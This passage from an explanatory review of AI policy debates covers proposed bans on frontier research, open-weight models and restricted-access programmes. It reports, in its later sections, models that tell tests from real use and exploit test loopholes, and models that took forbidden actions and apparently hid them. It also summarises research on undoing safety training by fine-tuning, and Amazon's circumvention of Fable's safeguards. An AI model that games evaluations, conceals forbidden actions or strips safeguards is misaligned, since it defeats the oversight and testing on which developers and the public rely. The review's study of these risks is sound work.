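- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

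An international technical body would divide this research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that must stop. Governments would commit not to fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. Each country would also have an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them what the limits are and punish violations. Researchers who accidentally produced a prohibited result would have a secure way to report it.

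Much would remain legal under the treaty. People could keep using existing AI models on monitored chips, and it encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The rules for training a model depend on how many arithmetic operations the training takes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
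| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for safety evaluations, self-driving cars or medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

Developers could already exceed these limits in 2025. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at their full rated speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

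Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose it anyway because better algorithms would undermine the limits on computing power. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, as one estimate suggests, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same assurance. After three years, a threshold of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

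Deciding which research to restrict would be hard. A better method for training a drug-discovery model might also improve general-purpose models, and its inventor might not know this. The draft treaty leaves such cases to the technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the boundary immediately, for up to thirty days. This flexibility would help the body keep up with a fast-moving field, but it could also make a legal research project illegal overnight.

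### How inspectors would look for forbidden research

A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 methods that could help governments check on one another, including interviews with researchers, search warrants, sting operations and automated reviews of code. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects. The treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and Scher suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for reports of financial wrongdoing.

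Inspectors would have an easier job because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and most people and companies obey the law. Many ideas that work in small experiments also fail at larger scales, so researchers have to test them on larger clusters, which are harder to hide. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

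However, early experiments can be very small. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Inspectors might still catch a secret group later, because a group that discovers a better algorithm will want to use it on a large cluster. If inspectors review the code for every training run there, they may notice an unpublished technique.

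That check fails if the group also has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. It becomes harder still if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any employees who might talk. A country would also have to admit on-site inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council had agreed unanimously. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own facilities and leave the other to rely on its spies.

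Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Defending the treaty, Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon. Readers who doubt that will see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against something that may never happen. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

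### The closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), another member of the MIRI team, argues that governments may lose the ability to impose such limits. He examines which developments would make restraint impossible even if every major government wanted it. He thinks some could be reversed, such as the political influence of AI companies or a country's refusal to admit inspectors. He considers progress in algorithms, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, almost impossible to reverse.

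Limits on training work only while dangerous models need a lot of computing power. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model now took a hundred times more computation than the treaty permits, it would fall within the limit in just over four years at the slower rate, or in less than fourteen months at the faster one. Governments could lower the limit, but eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train such a model, and they could not realistically monitor every home computer.

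A dangerous model that already exists is even harder to contain. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training, on different machines and at different stages. A government that ordered a model deleted could not prove to its rivals that every copy was gone, even if it was. Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, because keeping its weights secret afterwards would be much less reliable.

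Barnett advises acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. On its own, this reasoning could justify almost any restriction at almost any time, since the same uncertainty will exist next year. He avoids that by recommending fairly light measures for now: keeping track of chips, making developers report their models' abilities, and talking to other governments. None of these restricts research, so algorithmic progress, which he considers almost impossible to reverse, would continue as before. He expects governments would need to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

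### Voluntary silence

A research group can also choose to withhold its own results. MIRI (2018) announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was looking for basic concepts for directing a powerful AI system towards a chosen goal. It worried that these concepts might also help people build more powerful systems, perhaps five or ten years later and in ways nobody could foresee. When researchers expected to publish, they tended to avoid whole areas of thought in case they found something dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. A policy of restricting publication let them explore an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

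MIRI kept its research private partly because of the danger, but also because it thought its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research. MIRI had no product to protect, so the policy is a fairly clear example of secrecy without a commercial motive. The evidence that secrecy improved the research is weaker, because it consists of the researchers' own impressions. Outsiders could not compare what MIRI discovered in private with what it might have learned from their criticism.

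Some writers on LessWrong go further and urge safety researchers to share ideas about AI only in private, with people they trust. They argue that far more people are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, so almost any published insight will help the first group more. Others on the site reply that outsiders seldom have ideas that would help a leading laboratory, and that laboratories ignore most ideas that come without experimental evidence. If so, a speculative blog post does little harm and needs less caution than a successful experiment. Researchers who keep their ideas to themselves may also never learn that an idea is wrong or already well known.

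### Company secrecy

AI companies keep much more valuable secrets than MIRI did, and their safety reasons are harder to separate from their competitive ones. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and method, and the computing power used, and OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, adding a six-month wait for generative AI papers it considered strategic.

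Secrecy often serves both safety and profit, since a training method that helps a competitor may also help someone careless or malicious. The two motives are easier to tell apart when they conflict. A company that cared only about its lead would hide a harmless trick for cutting costs and publish a dangerous result if doing so won customers, while one that cared only about safety would do the opposite. By this test, a rule that singles out strategic papers looks mainly commercial. A fixed six-month wait also makes more sense as a head start over competitors than as protection against a danger that will outlast it. OpenAI's omissions are harder to judge, because both motives would explain them.

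Commercial secrecy can delay the development of a hostile AI system, whatever the company intends. But the secrecy lasts only as long as it is profitable, and the company keeps using the knowledge to build more powerful systems of its own. It may also withhold information that outsiders need to judge whether those systems are safe.

### Testing before release

Anthropic's Dario Amodei takes a much narrower position. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials considered action against open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter defending them, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software behind much of the internet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) names Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the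 signatories, and calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

Amodei replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*, published on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could keep its model secret, so a ban on open weights would not help. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with unintended aims. He thinks open weights may increase these risks because developers lose control of a model once they release it, but banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals.

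Amodei therefore wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before developers release any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models. He does not object to open-weight models near the frontier as such, and he thinks the tests should show whether they are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

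Amodei disagrees most with the belief of the letter's signatories that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while vaccines and other defences would take years. For an open-weight model, a test before release is the last chance to prevent this. But an American law could not make Moonshot test its models before putting them online in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and hopes that China would cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

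Commercial interests also complicate this debate. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland) reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors, which Amodei denied. His rejection of a ban counts in his favour, since a ban would have protected Anthropic from cheap Chinese models, though chip controls and mandatory tests could still burden its rivals. The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Google and OpenAI signed while keeping their own leading models closed. Fortune (2026) reports that in August Amodei again said he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

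### Sharing safety methods and withholding the rest

Restrictions can also slow the safety research that a delay is meant to give time for. Outside researchers cannot look for faults in a model they cannot access, or improve a safety technique that nobody has described to them. A common answer, in line with Bostrom's view of openness, is to publish safety methods and withhold results that mainly make AI more capable.

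This works well for some research. MIRI compared the ideal case to interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error in a calculation. It makes the calculation more trustworthy but never faster, so publishing it doesn't give anyone a more powerful computer. Safety tests and accident reports can often be similar, though a detailed account of a weakness may help attackers until somebody fixes it. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which might make open-weight models safer, but developers of those models could use the method only if someone shared it with them.

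Other research is harder to classify. MIRI's second comparison was probability theory, which is not itself a method for recognising cats in photographs but was central to the invention of systems that do so. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model a better product, which attracts money for building the next one. Studying how a model reaches its answers may reveal hidden aims, or show its developer how to make it more capable.

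The conflict is sharpest over AI systems that do research. Carlsmith considers them very important for safety, because human safety researchers are too few and too slow. But a system that can invent safety methods can probably also invent better training methods. Scher suggests preventing such systems from being built, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. Such a model would probably be a poor safety researcher too. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for safety research an irresponsible gamble, since the early systems might themselves be unsafe. Carlsmith thinks the effort is worth making even if the problem is very hard.

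Reviewers could instead examine each paper before publication, another of Scher's 28 methods. They could stop a paper that described a much cheaper way to train a frontier model, or ask for a few details to be removed. But they would be very unlikely to recognise an apparently harmless safety idea that somebody else would turn into a better training method years later.

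## The case for open research and open models

The letter Amodei answered, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", was one of two that week opposing a possible American ban on Chinese open-weight models. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that on 22 July more than 200 start-ups, in a group called the Little Tech Association, warned the government that a ban would hurt young companies and create a monopoly of AI giants. Much larger companies backed the second letter two days later.

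### What the July letter asks for

In the text Microsoft published, the signatories ask American policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They want the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defend distillation as a normal technique and want unlawful copying of closed models to be handled through narrower laws and contracts.

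The signatories' economic argument is that most tasks do not need a frontier model. A hospital or factory could run a cheap specialised model for routine work, keep its data on its own machines, and own any improvements it makes. On safety, they write that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Closed models, in their words, "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and each is a single point of failure in an economy that depends on a few of them. They concede that nobody can control weights after release, but think a ban is the wrong response.

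In the letter, no signatory promises to release a model or asks developers to publish their training methods, so a company could sign it without changing anything it does.

### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

Twenty-five companies signed at first. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. OpenAI joined within days. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic had still not signed. None of the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models is on the list.

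In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) doubts that the companies' stated reasons are their main ones. Users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips, partly by designing their own. Replit, which sells software built on other companies' models, would welcome cheaper ones. OpenAI's motive is less obvious, because open models compete with its products. Forlini suggests that OpenAI fears government control over which models companies may offer.

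The letter's request for more computing power would also benefit companies that sell chips or rent out computers. Sellers of closed models have at least as much at stake. In July OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth nearly $1 trillion and preparing to go public, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Artzi (2026) argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that free alternatives probably undermine such valuations. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, includes academics among the interested parties because open models are a "lifeline" for their research and his own. With so many interests involved, the number of signatories is poor evidence that their arguments are sound.

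### What outsiders have learned from open models

Someone who uses a closed model normally sees only its answers. A researcher with the weights can record the numbers inside the model as it works, change them, and watch how the answers change. Some research on how models reach their answers requires this access. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from repeating an experiment. Safety filters can also hinder legitimate studies. One project simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

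Much safety research on open models tests whether safeguards survive when somebody alters the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, collects several results. A small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can have the model write those examples itself. The gap in dangerous abilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with the model's size. Researchers also found that unlearning, which is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, tends to hide the knowledge instead. They broke the best unlearning methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

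Removing dangerous text before training has worked better. Casper and colleagues cite two research teams whose filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risks. Tse and colleagues report that it is much harder to train this knowledge back into such models than into models patched afterwards, and that the filtered models do no worse on unrelated tasks. One of the filters used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

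Another team found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues think filtering works when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but fails for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. Even a model trained on well-filtered data can use dangerous information that a user gives it.

These findings are useful to anyone who trains a model, but not all of them support releasing weights. Some of the experiments on undoing safeguards used fine-tuning services that companies sell for closed models. The research on filtering required control over the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out. Research on a model's inner workings makes the best case for releasing weights. It also supports releasing the weights of models fairly close to the frontier, because a small or old model may lack the abilities or faults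 researchers are looking for.

### Power over AI systems

Supporters of openness also worry about only a few companies and government agencies controlling the best models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, calls this "digital feudalism". If AI becomes necessary for most work, small businesses and public agencies would have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". They could not inspect the systems they depended on and could adapt them only a little.

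Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic at first gave access only to a fixed group of companies responsible for critical infrastructure. On 9 June 2026 it released a public version, Fable 5, which passed requests on risky subjects to an older model. The system notified users of the switch unless it flagged them for suspected distillation. Researchers protested, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the hidden switches visible too.

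On 12 June Amazon told the White House that it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not easily separate them from its other users, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable was available again in July, but customers had learned that a company or a government could take away a tool they relied on. The Stimson Center expects some countries to choose Chinese models for this reason.

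A user with a copy of the weights does not have this problem, because the copy keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its rules or receives an order from its government. Users can also decide what the model should refuse. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but Fable's safeguards could not identify the work as defensive. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 instead. Kapoor and colleagues point out that in ordinary uses, too, the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people who adapt open models can make different choices. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

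Rules that look neutral may strengthen the companies that already lead. A law that makes developers responsible for every misuse of their models is easier to obey for those that can monitor their users and close accounts. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules of this kind would favour closed systems and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

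However, open weights spread power less widely than these arguments suggest. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model or to run the largest open ones. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will reduce market concentration in chips and computing power. Users of an open model also depend on someone to pay for the next one. Volunteers can write much of an open-source program in their own time, but Artzi points out that training a model costs a great deal in hardware and energy. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps only companies with profitable side businesses will give frontier models away, and only for a time. Meta had already delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed.

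### Weights without methods, and methods without weights

Each argument for openness supports the release of something different, and most of them leave room for a compromise.

| Argument | What it supports releasing | What might serve instead |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny finds flaws | Weights, test results, and training data for some kinds of flaw | Full access for independent auditors |
| Safety researchers need to look inside models | Weights of fairly advanced models, often with data and methods | Access for vetted researchers |
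| A few companies should not control AI | Weights that competitors may use commercially | Cheaper computing power, more sellers of closed models |
| Users need systems that nobody can withdraw | Weights that users can keep and run | Private copies for approved customers |
| Restrictions need evidence of harm | Whatever the developer chooses | A ban limited to models with proven dangers |

A hospital that wants a model nobody else can switch off needs the weights, but not a paper on how the developer trained it. The developer can release the weights and still keep its best training methods from careless competitors. Most developers of open-weight models already do something like this.

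Scientists may need a model's training data and details of how it was made. Without the data, they cannot tell whether a model exaggerates a bias in it, or whether the model did well on a test because it had seen the questions during training. They also need to know developers' methods. Casper and colleagues could not precisely compare the cases where filtering worked with its failure in gpt-oss, because developers often do not report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it. They conclude that a science of safer open models depends on openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. A developer could publish its filtering method and test results in full while keeping a dangerous model private.

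Publishing every training method therefore needs a separate defence, such as the benefit to science or to smaller developers, and the July letter does not give one.

### Who has to prove what

AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. In its view, they should restrict a model only if they have enough evidence to be confident that it poses an unacceptable risk, and if less burdensome measures cannot reduce that risk. The commentary compares AI to electricity and the web, which it says nobody would restrict without specific proof of harm. It accepts restrictions on tools designed for crime.

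It also claimed in August 2025, before Mythos, that the best models offered malicious users only negligible advantages. The Stimson Center, which also supports open models, accepts that Mythos made AI-driven hacking a reality. Özcan and colleagues object to treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. If governments must wait for proof of harm, they may get it only after thousands of people have copied the model. But a rule requiring proof of safety would be just as hard to satisfy, since no test can rule out every misuse.

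### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues offered a way to make this argument more precise. They ask how much an open model adds to the risk that people already face from closed models, web search and other technology. This addition is the marginal risk. Their test has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how great the risk is without open models.
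3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For example, open language models can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet. Two studies from early 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, though later models are much more capable. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They stress that these six studies are not necessarily wrong, but are not enough on their own to show an added risk.

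They assessed the marginal risk in two cases. The first was the automated search for weaknesses in software. They judged the risk low because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same ones, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. The second was sexual images of real people made without their consent, where they judged the risk considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without any skill produce them, and users could adapt a model to a particular victim. People had already been harmed, the models ran on a laptop or even a phone, and there was no good defence.

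The test can thus count against an open model, and its result can change. The low rating for software rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. After Mythos, someone would have to redo that analysis. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond the risk from closed models.

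The choice of comparison can also hide a growing danger. Suppose each new release makes a serious attack in any given year 10% more likely than it was with the models already available. No single release looks alarming, but after ten the chance is about 2.6 times its starting level, and after twenty, 6.7 times. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and proposes setting a tolerable level of risk before comparing anything with it. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to review from time to time whether a series of acceptable releases has added up to an unacceptable total.

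A fixed limit also creates a problem when many developers release models. The developer whose model crosses the limit may have added very little risk, and will object to stopping when its competitors did not. If it holds back and a competitor releases a similar model anyway, the marginal risk of releasing its own falls to almost nothing. The test is therefore better suited to judging a single release than to deciding when a whole industry should stop.

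Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test also does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over, so the test helps with misuse but offers little on systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Tse and colleagues also omit loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse than it is with closed models.

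### What supporters answer about irreversibility

The hardest objection to open weights is that a developer cannot correct a mistake in copies that others have already downloaded. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss, its later open-weight release, because downloaded copies would keep working.

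The July signatories argue that a ban on open models would do lasting damage, because defenders will need comparable models when attackers have advanced AI. AI Frontiers argues that the model is only one place to stop an attack. Banks can block payments, security companies can repair software, and suppliers can control the materials for weapons. The Stimson Center would rather spend money on these defences than on tightening restrictions, because it expects open models to match Mythos within a year. It grants that a temporary limit may have been right for the first model of its kind.

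Better defences would also help against closed models, but how much they can do is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little concrete evidence on whether measures to make society more resilient are effective against AI-related harm.

Tse and colleagues answer the objection in more detail, and their framework is notable because Z.ai, a company that releases weights, contributed to it. They would judge an open model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make of it, so testers should try to strip its safeguards and train it for harm before release. They would also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. A model in their middle category of risk should go first to vetted users or stay on the developer's machines, and one that crosses a red line should not be released at all. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in a similar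 order. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then gained access over the internet, and the company released the weights last, after the safety evaluations.

Such a procedure makes it less likely that a model that is too dangerous will be released. If one is released anyway, the framework can recommend only that other people strengthen their defences, so safety depends heavily on the tests before release. AI Frontiers would also accept compulsory outside tests if necessary, which brings it close to Amodei's proposal. The remaining disagreement is over models with unclear test results, which AI Frontiers would let developers release, while Tse and colleagues want a wider margin of safety. Unclear results may become common, because according to Tse and colleagues frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

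## The case for controlling access and hardware instead of ideas

Some people accept that ideas about AI will spread whatever anyone does. But a developer that keeps a model's weights private can still choose who uses the model, and a government can track the chips that training requires. On this view, most research should remain unrestricted, and controls should focus on finished models and hardware.

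MIRI's draft treaty would control chips too, but it would also ban some research because MIRI expects better algorithms to undermine limits on computing power. Anyone who wants to control only access and hardware has to explain why that would be enough. Anthropic is fairly close to the access-and-hardware position. It keeps its weights private, decides who may use its models' most dangerous abilities, and supports tighter controls on chips.

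### The decision to limit Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model could also write programs that exploited such flaws, often without human help. Anthropic expected other AI developers to have models this capable before long, and wanted the people responsible for important software to fix its flaws first.

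Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for weaknesses and simulate attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

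Outsiders could check part of the claim. Anthropic described three sets of flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but Anthropic can later show that the text matches the hash to prove that it knew of the flaw in April.

Anthropic states in the model's system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, that its safety policy did not require the restriction, and concludes that catastrophic risks remained low. The company was therefore more cautious than its policy required, but it could have chosen otherwise, and so could a competitor with a similar model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, thought Anthropic's model was the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer had initially withheld from the public entirely.

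Limiting the number of customers does little to protect against a model with unintended aims, because the developer's own staff use the model first. Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic had anticipated this problem and, for the first time, spent 24 hours testing whether a model might damage internal systems before allowing widespread use inside the company. The system card reports rare cases in which Anthropic's models took clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to hide what they had done.

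On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need very robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Mythos 5 goes to trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards removed.

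Anthropic may have finished its safeguards that week, or it may have decided that weaker ones were enough. Amazon found a way around them within three days, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

### How restricted access works

The first step is to keep the weights on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, so users receive only the model's answers. The developer then decides what each user may do. Since October 2026 Anthropic has sorted applicants into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

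| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing programs that exploit flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, longer at busy times |
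| Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation gives its registration details and describes its security work. For the second tier, a company's own testing team must also provide evidence that it has a security programme and competent testers, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test. Anthropic reviews third-tier applications with the US government. The original Glasswing members move into this tier.

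Some safeguards still apply after approval. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data are forbidden in all three tiers, and approval for security work does not extend to dangerous biology. Anthropic runs a separate programme for life scientists. Restricted access is becoming common in both security and biology. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre about an article in Time, lists GPT-Rosalind and Mythos as restricted-access models.

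Monitoring begins once the user has access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags. However, some customers who were already exempt from data retention may remain so, which presumably leaves Anthropic with less data to examine if one of them misuses the model.

Finally, the developer can withdraw permission. Anthropic may narrow or end access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also suspends access for every group of users in an organisation that connects through its developer console if the organisation exceeds the limit for its tier. Withdrawing access stops further use, which a developer cannot do once users have downloaded a model's weights. But users still know about any flaws the model has found for them, and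 they keep any attack programs they have saved.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, are available with standard safeguards. Approved defenders in the Blue tier get fewer refusals from some of these models, but not from Astra. The Red tier, for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, also offers fewer refusals from Astra and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval.

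Individuals can apply only for the Blue tier. They must verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Approved users still have to turn on the extra permissions. Buying an expensive contract does not guarantee approval, and customers may not resell their access or build it into a product for others.

In April Anthropic withheld a whole general-purpose model. OpenAI now sells general-purpose models widely and reserves specialised models and looser safeguards for approved users, and Anthropic has done much the same since the release of Fable. Both companies now restrict particular abilities more than whole models. This lets far more people benefit from a powerful model, but it makes safety depend on the safeguards in the public version.

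OpenAI describes its programme as an "identity and trust-based framework". Such a framework works best against attackers who have a bad record or use a false identity. A qualified security tester with a clean record can pass every check and misuse the model later.

### Who may defend themselves

The main political objection is that private companies decide which organisations get the best defensive tools. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that one private company now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known piece of software. Platformer adds that the company had become a much more attractive target for thieves, since anyone who stole the model's weights would get all of these ways to attack at once.

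Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools. It had about 200 partners at the time, at most 0.1 per cent of those who would need the tools. It argued, in effect, that a few well-chosen partners can protect many others. If the maintainers of a widely used program fix it, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

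This is a good reason to start with the makers of shared software, but it doesn't help a hospital whose weaknesses lie in its own old or badly configured systems. It also doesn't help an organisation that needs the model urgently. Two days is a long wait for a company whose network is under attack, even if it is short for planned work. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model in July because Fable's safeguards hindered its investigation of an attack.

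Anthropic also has commercial interests in these decisions, even if it treats every applicant fairly, because some applicants are its competitors. It sells Claude Security, a product that searches customers' code for flaws and now runs on Mythos 5.2. Other security companies need Anthropic's permission before they use the restricted abilities to serve their own customers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers query the model directly.

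Governments can abuse this power too. The Stimson Center notes that the White House's restrictions on Fable and Mythos in June followed a public dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. It worries that officials could use safety measures to discipline companies that displease them. It also argues that restricting access diverts money and attention from better defences, and notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget. But a government can pay for both restrictions and better defences. The Stimson Center does not show that the restrictions led to the proposed cut, or that officials would otherwise have spent more on defence.

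An independent organisation could take over some of the decisions. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it suggested that a body that includes companies and public agencies might eventually run large security projects like it. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals. As of November, Anthropic was still making most of the decisions, and the US government was involved in the highest tier.

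### When access leaks

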